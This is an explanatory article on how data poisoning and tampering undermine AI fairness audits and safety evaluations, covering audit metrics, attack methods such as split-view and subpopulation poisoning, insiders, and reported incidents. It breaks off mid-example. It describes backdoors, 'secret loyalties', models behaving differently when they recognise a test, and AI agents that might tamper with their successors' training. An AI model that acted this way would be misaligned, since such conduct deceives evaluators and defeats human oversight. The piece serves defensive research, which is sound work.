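# Data poisoning and data tampering as threats to the validity of AI fairness and safety evaluations

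## What fairness and safety evaluations claim, and what they assume about data

Data tampering means deliberately altering, selecting or leaking an artificial intelligence (AI) model's training or test data in a way that changes the model's behavior or scores. Data poisoning is a form of tampering in which an attacker changes or adds training records so that the model behaves as the attacker wants.

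A fairness evaluation, or bias audit, checks whether a model treats groups of people differently, such as men and women applying for a loan. A safety evaluation checks how often a model does something dangerous, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In both cases, the evaluator observes the model on a limited set of data and draws conclusions about cases outside it. If someone has interfered with the data, those conclusions can be false even if the evaluator's calculations are correct.

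### Training data and test data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a lender that wants to predict repayment starts with records of old loans. Each record holds facts about the applicant, such as income and existing debts, and a label for whether the loan was repaid. A training program runs the records through the function, compares each prediction with the label, and repeatedly shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting rule comes from the records rather than being written by hand, so anyone who can change the records has some control over the rule. Large language models learn in much the same way. They learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and developers then train them further on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests.

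A model can memorise its training records, so a low error on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new data. Developers therefore test the model on data held back from training. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the rise of this practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from the researchers it funded, DARPA began to publish data for specific tasks and judge the resulting systems on unseen data.

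The reasoning resembles that of an opinion poll. Take a model $f$, an evaluation set $D_e$ of inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and a rule $\ell$ that scores each prediction. The tester can compute the average error on the records in hand,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

but wants to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over the whole population from which the records came. Nobody can observe that second quantity directly. The first serves as an estimate of it, and only under conditions.

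### What a bias audit reports

A bias audit applies the same reasoning to the rates at which groups receive favourable decisions. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. The audited company holds the model and all the data, and hands over a subset, the audit sample. An auditor computes a fairness metric on this sample. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, can demand the full data and check whether the sample is representative.

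Three metrics recur in this literature. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a favourable decision, $A$ for the group (with values $a$ and $b$), and $Y=1$ for a person whom the labels mark as deserving a favourable decision. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\text{DPD} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)|.$$

The disparate impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher:

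$$\text{DIR} = \frac{\min\left[P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a),\; P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)\right]}{\max\left[P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a),\; P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)\right]}.$$

Equal opportunity holds when the deserving members of both groups have the same chance of a favourable decision, so that this difference is zero:

$$\text{EOD} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)|.$$

Suppose a lender's model approves 3,000 of 5,000 men and 2,100 of 5,000 women. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the demographic parity difference is 0.18 and the disparate impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The ratio is below the common threshold of 0.8, which the lender would have reached by approving 2,400 women. Researchers often treat a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adopts this convention but warns that it is not legally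 binding.

The two figures can lead to opposite conclusions. A stricter lender that approves 6% of men and 4.2% of women has the same ratio of 0.70 but a difference of only 0.018, so it fails the ratio convention and passes the difference convention. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, cites advice against ratios because they are harder to interpret. The auditor must also decide which outcome is favourable, because many credit models predict default, where a higher rate is worse.

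A decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity by passing over the qualified members of a group and choosing unqualified ones, a well-known weakness that *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) recounts. Equal opportunity avoids this weakness but depends on labels. Suppose the labels mark exactly 3,000 men and 2,100 women as able to repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The equal opportunity difference is then zero, although the ratio is still 0.70. But if 2,800 women could in fact have repaid, the lender has approved only three quarters of them, and the true difference is 0.25. Somebody who alters labels in the audit sample can therefore change the equal opportunity difference without changing any decisions, while the other two metrics stay the same.

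The 0.8 threshold comes from American hiring guidelines from 1978. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's text (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

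The four-fifths rule was never a legal limit for lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not contain it, and the law has recently moved further from it. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its lending regulation to state that the act recognises no liability for disparate impact, meaning policies that are neutral on paper and unequal in effect (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). Two organisations sued to block it in October, according to an announcement for their lawyers (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Disparate impact remains a ground for liability in home lending under the Fair Housing Act, and also under some state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

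The hiring guidelines are also in doubt. A June 2026 Justice Department opinion concluded that they are unlawful, and the federal personnel office, OPM, has struck them from its regulations. The commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors and researchers still use 0.8 as a convention, as do the examples here.

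### What a safety test reports

In a safety test, the evaluator gives a model a set of requests and counts how often it refuses or how often it fails. If a model gives harmful help for 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests, its failure rate is 3%. Many testers also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The grader that decides which answers were harmful may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts answers into categories) or another language model.

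Developers also use fixed sets of questions to measure bias in language models. The best known is BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks across 53 models, found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so the bias claims in those releases often depend on one public set of questions.

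A failure rate also reflects both the model and the test procedure. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a crossed evaluation of five safety benchmarks in which scores depended on the details of the test protocol. The benchmarks measured concrete kinds of harm reasonably well, but measured harms that depend on norms or context much less well. A reported failure rate of 3% therefore means little unless the tester specifies the requests, settings and grader used.

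### From a measured rate to a rate in use

The word "validity" is commonly used to describe either an evaluation instrument or the conclusions drawn from it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on failure rates in safety testing, uses the first sense, defining validity as the extent to which a procedure "measures what it purports to measure". *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) summarises the second sense from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define validity as how well theory and evidence support the interpretations and uses of test scores.

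The second use suits audits better, because the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. An evaluation is valid, in the sense that matters here, when its result supports the claim that somebody draws from it about the model in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the structure as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$: a measurement, together with certain assumptions, yields an inference. In the lender's case the measurement is a ratio of 0.70 on 10,000 past applications. The inference is that the model will approve women at about 0.70 times the rate of men among future applicants. Four premises carry the auditor from one to the other:

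1. Same model: the model that the auditor tested is the model that the company uses.
2. Representative inputs: the test inputs resemble the inputs that the model meets in use.
3. Independent test material: the test material did not shape the training, and nobody picked it with the result in view.
4. Correct scoring: the labels, the group attributes and the graders' verdicts are right.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for the narrower inference from a test set to the population it was drawn from. The data must be independent of the model, the records must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. The first two conditions correspond to the independence and representativeness premises. An audit also needs the other two premises, because it makes a claim about a particular system in use and not only about an abstract function.

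The condition about size differs from the others because an auditor can calculate the effect of chance. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the 95% margin around the lender's difference of 0.18 is about 0.02 either way. With 50 of each, it would be about 0.19, and the auditor could not rule out a gap of zero. More records reduce this uncertainty, but they don't correct the error when another condition fails. If somebody has tampered with a large sample, for example, the margin will be narrow but centered on the wrong number.

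Evaluations also assume that the model tested is the same as the model in use. Lafargue and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for breaking this assumption. The company's cars detected test conditions and ran cleanly only during the test, so regulators did not measure how the cars ran on the road. An attacker who targets data can break the same assumption by poisoning the records used to retrain a model after its audit.

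Representative inputs are hard to obtain even when all parties are honest. The EEOC lets employers keep records on a sample of applicants only if the sample suits the applicant population and is large enough. Safety tests are harder still, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in which covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced the thought that this was a test. An attacker can make test inputs unrepresentative by planting a backdoor, behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger that ordinary test inputs do not contain.

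Independence between test data and model can be partly lost, for example when developers repeatedly consult the same test set while improving the model. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this need not invalidate the inference, but it can widen the margin of error considerably. Tampering breaks independence when someone leaks test questions into training data or chooses an audit sample for the result it gives. Such a sample is often unrepresentative too, but a skilled company will try to keep it looking like the full data.

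Correct scoring gets the least attention of the four premises. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used benchmark configurations for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and found that no one had assessed the judging step for any of them in a way that would let a reader convert the score into an estimate of ability. Several of these benchmarks apply a fixed rule, which gives consistent verdicts but may be the wrong rule. An attacker can make the scoring incorrect by altering labels or group attributes, or by corrupting the grader.

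### Tampering, error, inherited bias and change

Tampering is deliberate, unlike other things that can distort an evaluation, such as honest error. A clerk might enter the wrong sex on a form, or a programmer might write a script that mistakenly drops every tenth file.

Inherited bias can occur even when the records are accurate and nobody has tampered with them. Rouzer states that lenders in 2023 still refused mortgages to applicants of colour at higher rates than to white applicants, regardless of credit score and income. A model that learns from such decisions will tend to repeat them, and an audit on untampered data should find the resulting gap.

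Populations also change. A recession brings applicants unlike those the model has handled before, and last year's ratio no longer describes this year's lending. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its main example, argues that users, environments and operating conditions change after deployment for AI systems in general, so evaluators need to state which claim a measurement supports and under which conditions.

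The boundary is less clear in practice. Suppose a developer collects text from the web that happens to include the questions and answers of a public safety test. This is contamination, the presence of test material in training data, whether by accident or by design. It is not tampering, since nobody intended it, but the score is no longer reliable evidence of safety because the model may be reciting answers. If the developer then discovers the overlap and features this test in its safety report because the score is so good, it has selected evaluation data for the result. That is tampering, even though no record has changed. Answers can also leak during the test itself. *The Evaluation Differential* considers a model that recognises a benchmark while being tested and looks up the answer key, so that its score partly measures skill at web research.

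A clean-up of the lender's records is harder to judge. Before the audit, an analyst deletes 1,000 applications with missing fields. All 1,000 had been refused, and 900 came from women, perhaps because the form asks for an unbroken employment history. That leaves 2,100 approvals among 4,100 women and 3,000 among 4,900 men. The approval rate is now 0.51 for women and 0.61 for men, so the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.84 and the lender passes.

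This is an honest mistake if the analyst wrote the rule beforehand for ordinary reasons of data quality, but it is tampering if the analyst tried several rules and kept the one that gave a passing result. The resulting file is the same in both cases, so no statistical test on it can reveal the motive. An auditor can establish when the rule was written and whether the model in use also leaves incomplete applications unscored. If it does, the smaller sample may be the right one for a claim about the model, but it is unlikely to be right for a claim about how the lender treats women. If the model does score them, the 0.84 is wrong regardless of the analyst's motive.

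Conversely, an attack can do real harm and leave the evaluation sound. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) poisoned training data to make models less fair to one sex. They used three datasets, on credit, repeat offending and drug use, split each into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and put poisoned records into the training part only. They measure the amount of poison relative to the clean records, so 100 poisoned records added to 1,000 clean ones count as 0.10. In that example, the poison fraction (the share of all training data that the attacker has altered or added) is about 9%.

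In the anchoring attack described by Mehrabi and colleagues, the attacker places misleading records close to real ones and needs no knowledge of the test data. The trained model treats the groups more unequally, and the wider gap can be measured on clean test records. All four premises can hold in such a case, and an auditor can report the gap accurately without learning what caused it. One motive the paper suggests even depends on a sound audit, since an adversary may want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. Their other method, an influence attack, tunes the poisoned records against the test set itself, so the damage measured there may overstate the damage elsewhere.

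## Who can alter the data, at what point, and what has been recorded

Many people handle a model's data before an auditor sees any of it. The data for a large language model starts with web pages that strangers wrote. Developers copy those pages in bulk, buy or commission more data, and filter everything. In pre-training, they train a first version of the model on what remains. In post-training, they train it further, usually by fine-tuning, on much smaller sets of good answers and refusals. Somebody writes or selects the test questions, and a grader scores the answers. The data for a lender's model goes through fewer steps because most of it comes from the lender's own files, but those files still go through labelling, cleaning, testing and scoring.

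Different people have access at each stage, and their tampering tends to break different premises of an evaluation:

| Stage | Who can alter the data | Premise most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who publishes or edits a web page, or takes over an old web address | Representative inputs, if the poison plants a backdoor; independent test material, if it contains test questions |
| Purchase and labelling | Data vendors, annotators, AI systems that write examples | Correct scoring, if the same labels later serve in the test |
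| Filtering | Employees who build the filters, AI systems that do the sorting | Independent test material, if the filter lets test questions through |
| Fine-tuning | Employees, vendors, publishers of ready-made datasets and models, users whose ratings feed back into training | Same model, if the change comes after the test; representative inputs, if it plants a backdoor |
| Test construction | The audited company, its employees, authors of public benchmarks | Representative inputs; independent test material |
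| Scoring | Human graders, and whoever trains or configures an automatic one | Correct scoring |

### Outsiders and the open web

Developers of large models copy billions of web pages, far more than people could read. An attacker can easily publish a poisoned page but usually can't know whether it will end up in a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could know this for many public datasets.

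The large public image datasets of that time were lists. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 408 million web addresses with captions. It leaves out the images because storage costs, privacy and copyright make them hard to distribute, so everyone who trains on the dataset downloads them afresh. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed one decides which image the next downloader receives, while the list and its captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who train on it see different images.

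For $60, a buyer of lapsed domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of face images from 2014. Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M, a similar list, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

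Carlini and colleagues tested whether such small shares of poisoned data could affect a model. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. Attacks meant to make the model mislabel a chosen picture succeeded 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. Such filters can also serve as graders, so poisoning one could distort a safety score.

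Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to just before an article is copied. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot even after they remove it from the live site.

The prices and shares date from 2022 and 2023. Six of the datasets have since added checks that would reveal a swapped image, but three newer ones came out without such checks after the first version of the paper was public.

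### Vendors, users and AI systems

Developers commission much of their post-training data. Annotators write sample answers, rank a model's replies or label records, often for a vendor that delivers the finished file, so the developer may never meet them. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting advanced AI systems from secret modification, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend extra scrutiny for such purchases and say that vendors still need better ways to prove that nobody altered the data.

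Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker generally needs inside access to reach post-training data, because most of it is private. They note an exception for systems that learn from user feedback, where a group of users could provoke slanted answers and then rate them highly. Many smaller developers are more exposed than the leading companies because they build on datasets and models that others have published. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. An outsider can therefore reach the late stages of training if the developer downloads the datasets or models used there.

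AI systems now write part of the training data. If someone has compromised the model that writes it, a model trained on that data may inherit the problem, and reading the text may not reveal this. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model with some trait generates data unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that data still acquires it. The effect appears only when both models derive from the same base model, as is common when a company uses one of its models to train another. An attacker can also weaken a data filter by corrupting the data used to train it, which makes the main training data easier to poison.

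### What an insider can do that an outsider cannot

An outsider who poisons web pages does not know which will survive filtering or how they will influence the model. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". If a filter removes 999 of every 1,000 poisoned documents, an outsider can compensate by planting 1,000 times as many. Because a backdoor needs so few documents, the total may still be a tiny share of a large model's training text. An insider who has read the filter's code can write documents that it misses, and so needs to plant far fewer.

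Insiders can also access the data used in the late stages of training, where datasets are smaller and each example has more influence on the model. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text, because they expect attacks to come from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

The insider's greatest advantage against an evaluation, however, is access to both the training data and the test data. In their experiments, Mehrabi and colleagues poisoned only the training data, so clean test records exposed the harm. Suppose instead that an employee of the lender relabels a quarter of the women who repaid as having defaulted, before anyone splits the file of old loans into training and test records. The model learns to refuse women like them. The test records contain the same false labels, so the equal opportunity difference can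 be close to zero even though the model rejects many women who would have repaid.

The audited company can alter the data without breaking into any system. It chooses the training data, often supplies the audit sample, and can retrain the model after the auditor has left.

### Sabotage, subversion and the likely attackers

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by their aim. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less capable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes a model serve the attacker. In the simplest form of subversion, the model leans towards one political side in all its answers. Backdoors are harder to detect, and the most advanced form is a "secret loyalty", where a model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations without needing a particular trigger.

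They consider sabotage and political bias fairly easy to detect, because sabotage lowers benchmark scores and political bias shows up as slanted answers to repeated questions. This is true only if the tests are sound. An insider who degrades a model could also leak benchmark questions into its training data, and the score might not fall.

The report names four kinds of attacker:

- Nation-states are the most likely in its judgement. They have money and skilled staff and can recruit employees of AI companies, though exposure would bring diplomatic costs.
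- Insiders may act out of ideology or a grievance, or for a foreign government. The report rates an attack by them as moderately likely.
- Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but their limited skills would mostly confine them to crude poisoning of public data.
- AI agents with aims of their own might tamper with the training of their successors. Companies already use models for coding and plan to automate AI research, which would give such an agent many opportunities.

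Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who want money, because ransomware or the theft of a model would pay better. That is reasonable for the government and military systems they have in mind, but not for audits. A lender that fails a bias audit may lose business or face a lawsuit, so its managers have a financial motive to alter the data. Banerjee and Aarne come closest to this case when they warn about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need. They also leave out activists, although some have publicly announced their attacks.

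### Recorded cases

Poison Fountain, a public campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to a practically endless supply of faulty code. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. A source inside the project told The Register, a technology news site, that its members work for major American AI companies. The attempt is certain because the organisers advertise it, but there is no evidence yet of an effect. Landymore reports no damage to any model, and could not tell how many sites would join or whether AI companies would filter out the code.

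The best-known claim of a successful attack concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. To show that such attacks are already happening, Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" backdoored R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Their source is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). The repository held jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, for more than 25 models. With no internet connection, R1 dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny's work and asked it to behave accordingly. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned this from the repository.

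This is weak evidence of poisoning. R1 may well have trained on the repository, which was public and well known. But the post describes no inspection of the training data and no control, such as the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. A poorly guarded model might have complied with that too. A similar trick worked on another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, for a different reason. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Pliny's explanation that the model used its search tool and found text Pliny had put online months before. That attack happened while the model was in use and did not involve its training data.

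The evidence for interference is much stronger in the case of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, though most of it concerns code. The company dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports the company's statement that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected, and that online reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract.

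In a podcast interview that 杨 (2026) quotes at length in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, the former intern admits using a program to stop or freeze a colleague's training jobs about five times in ten days, but denies that this was poisoning. Five former colleagues responded under their own names with a much longer list of accusations, which 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises. They allege that he added noise to the parameters of a component that processes text, and altered the training program so that it increased the model's error while the logs looked normal. They also say he changed how the program shuffled the data, so that nobody could reproduce a failure.

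The intern's own project was an image generator, and he gave colleagues a model to try. One of the accusations, made by those colleagues, is that it was really PixArt, a freely available model, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). If so, they were judging a different model from the one they thought they were, which breaks the same-model premise. However, the trial was informal and the allegation is unproven. The same article says that ByteDance has appealed and the case is still open.

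IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that another insider, an algorithm engineer, received a sentence of five years and ten months in Beijing's first criminal case over the sabotage of an AI model. The offence was damaging a computer information system, so the conviction alone does not establish that the engineer poisoned any data.

Insiders can also help an attacker by stealing information, without altering any data. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) describes the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of planting recording devices in the company's offices. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. If spying exposed details of a company's filters, an outsider would gain one of an insider's main advantages.

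No one has confirmed that tampering invalidated a fairness audit or a safety evaluation in any of these cases. If a confirmed case exists elsewhere, it is not well known.

### Why so few proven effects

Attempts are common but proven effects are rare, perhaps because poisoning a real model is hard when outsiders can't control what survives filtering, and because most criminals have better ways to make money. Carlini and colleagues also looked for split-view attacks that had already happened. They searched CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million images for which they still had the original pictures, for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one suspicious domain, whose new owner had bought it to resell and was serving an advertisement in place of every picture. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M.

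The same search gives some support to the usual reply that successful tampering would seldom be noticed. By August 2022, about 183 million of the images in LAION-400M had changed since its release. Websites routinely resize, replace and remove pictures, and the researchers could look closely at only a few thousand domains. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models because it is secret. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator add that planted text may show no effect for months, since developers retrain their models only at intervals.

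The ByteDance case also suggests that detection can be slow. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) gives the former colleagues' timeline but warns that it is one side's account. In their version, the interference began in March 2024 and continued until they caught the intern on July 30, partly because the scripts imitated hardware faults. Skilled engineers were watching these projects and knew that something was wrong. A backdoor would have been harder for them to notice, because training would have appeared to go well.

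The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against attacks if attacks are likely to be exposed. Suppose there had been 20 successful attacks, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure. The probability that all 20 would stay hidden is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the probability would be below one in a million. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent attacks of the kind that ordinary tests reveal, such as crude sabotage, but poor evidence against backdoors or a carefully chosen audit sample. Still, hidden attacks can't be assumed to be common just because they would be hard to see. For now, most of what is known about the effects of poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers plant the poison themselves.

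## Poisoned training data that makes a model openly unfair

The simplest data poisoning attack on fairness makes a model treat one group worse on ordinary records, without any trigger. For example, the lender's model refuses more women than before. An audit on clean records can still measure the gap, but an audit may miss it if the test records are also poisoned.

### How an attacker chooses the records

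An attacker who can touch only the data has no direct control over the model's parameters. The attacker picks some records, the developer trains on the whole file, and the attack succeeds or fails according to what that training produces. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; G(\hat{\theta};\, D_v) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

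The developer solves the problem on the right by training the model, which finds the parameters $\hat{\theta}$ that give the lowest error $L$ on the clean records $D_c$ and the poisoned records $D_p$ together. The attacker solves the problem on the left, looking for the set $D_p$ that gives the trained model the largest gap $G$ between groups. The attacker measures that gap on separate, clean records $D_v$ because the aim is to harm real applicants. To judge a single candidate record, the attacker has to work out how it would change the parameters that training finds.

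Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, set out to lower the disparate impact ratio by poisoning training data. The ratio is a poor guide for choosing poisoned records because it changes only when an applicant's predicted outcome switches between refusal and approval. They replaced it with a smoother score that rises as the model becomes more likely to refuse the disadvantaged group and approve the other. The attacker can then calculate which direction to change a poisoned record so that the retrained model scores higher. The attack disguised these records only by keeping each value within the range of the real data.

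### What the attacks did to fairness and accuracy

A fall in accuracy can reveal an attack, since developers watch accuracy even when they ignore fairness. Solans and colleagues therefore tracked both. They used synthetic datasets of 2,000 records each and COMPAS, a dataset on 6,167 offenders from Broward County, Florida, whose labels record whether each person was rearrested within two years of release. In one version of the attack, the attacker knew the model and its training data. In the other, the attacker had only similar data, trained a substitute model on it, and designed the poisoned data to work against the substitute.

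Both versions widened the gap between groups. On COMPAS, more people in the disadvantaged group missed a favourable prediction they deserved, and more people in the advantaged group received one they did not deserve. Solans and colleagues' graphs show that accuracy fell modestly, except under the attack through a substitute, which became erratic and cut accuracy drastically once the share of poison passed about 20%. Poison designed for one simple model, logistic regression, also worked on several others but had less effect on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions.

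Mehrabi and colleagues added up to one poisoned record for every clean one. Their influence attack makes a person's sex predict which side of the model's approval line that person falls on, and how far from it. A setting controls how much the attack also reduces accuracy. The cruder anchoring attack adds near-copies of a refused man labelled as approvals, and near-copies of an approved woman labelled as refusals. The influence attack damaged fairness the most, while anchoring generally reduced accuracy less. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy had little effect on fairness, a result Solans and colleagues also found. Bad data does not automatically produce a large gap between groups, so a sudden gap needs its own explanation.

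Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, give exact figures for the anchoring attacks and for a stronger attack of their own. Their attack adds records in which everyone in the advantaged group has the favourable label and everyone in the other group has the unfavourable one. It concentrates on the kinds of people for whom a substitute model does not yet predict those labels. They tested it on the same three data sources as Mehrabi and colleagues, with four types of model for each.

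The abstract speaks of injecting a "small fraction" of poisoned records, but the main results come from adding as many poisoned records as there were clean ones, a poison fraction of 50%. At that dose, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 percentage points, and the demographic parity difference rose by between 0.11 and 0.79. The COMPAS results for two types of model show how much the outcome depends on the attack and its target:

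| Attack, at a poison fraction of 50% | Logistic regression: accuracy | Logistic regression: parity difference | Decision tree: accuracy | Decision tree: parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, version that best kept accuracy | −0.3 points | +0.155 | −1.3 points | −0.072 |
| Random anchoring, most unfair version | −13.4 points | +0.608 | −1.7 points | −0.057 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | −28.1 points | +0.768 | −30.6 points | +0.775 |

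A developer would probably investigate a loss of 28 points before putting the model to use. The loss is hard to avoid with an attack this extreme, because a model that decided purely by sex would be right on only about 51% of the COMPAS records, by the paper's counts. The gentler anchoring attack is more worrying because it widened the gap by 0.155 with almost no loss of accuracy. That increase alone would take a perfectly even model past the 0.1 convention. But the attack needed half the training data, and on decision trees it slightly narrowed the gap. An outsider would struggle to plant that much in a lender's files, though an insider might manage it.

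### Groups that no audit lists

Attackers need far fewer poisoned records when they target a small group. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe attacks that raise the error rate for one subgroup while barely changing predictions for everyone else. The attacker defines the subgroup by a combination of features, such as race, sex and education, or uses a clustering algorithm to find similar records. The attacker then adds records from that subgroup with the wrong label, a method called label flipping.

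The dose is the number of poisoned records per member of the target group, so a dose of 2 means two poisoned records for every member. One of the datasets was UCI Adult, which has 48,843 rows of demographic information used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. At a dose of 2, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The groups in this experiment had between 10 and 100 members, so even the largest attack added only about 200 records. Clusters found by a program were usually easier to harm, and the error rate in the worst-hit cluster rose by 66.7 percentage points.

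The attacks had little effect on the rest of the population. At a dose of 1, average accuracy outside the worst-hit groups fell by at most 2.9 points across four datasets, and usually by less than 1.5. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirmed with stronger attacks that some groups in the Adult data are much easier to harm than others. An auditor who finds one small group unharmed therefore can't assume that other groups are unharmed too.

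Suppose a lender's model approves 3,000 of 5,000 men and 2,500 of 5,000 women, a ratio of 0.83. One hundred of the women run market stalls, and the model approves 60 of them. An attacker then poisons the training data so that the model refuses all 100. The women's approval rate falls from 50% to 48.8% and the ratio from 0.83 to 0.81, so the lender still passes an audit with a threshold of 0.8. The audit is correct about women as a whole, but it doesn't show that the model treats every group of women fairly.

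Checking every possible group is impractical. Five features with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so an audit sample of 10,000 people would average fewer than ten per combination.

Automatic defences also cannot stop every attack of this kind. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if a model decides each group's cases from that group's records alone, an attacker can corrupt its decisions for the smallest group by adding fewer than twice as many records as the group contains. Once false labels outnumber true ones within the group, a defence cannot tell from the data alone which are false. Jagielski and colleagues note that the proof does not cover defences with human input. Carefully labelled validation data could expose the attack, but whoever collects it has to know which groups to include.

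### When the test records come from the poisoned file

When false labels enter the file before the developer splits it, as in the earlier case of the lender's employee, only some metrics show the harm. For example, a file might hold 1,000 loan records, 800 from men and 200 from women. The labels mark 480 of the men and 100 of the women as people who should get a loan. Forty of those 100 women have taken a long break from paid work, and nobody else in the file has. An attacker changes these 40 labels, 4% of the total, from approval to refusal.

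We assume for simplicity that the model learns the labels perfectly. It refuses anyone with a long career break, so it approves 60 of the 200 women. Their approval rate drops from 50% to 30%, while the men's stays at 60%.

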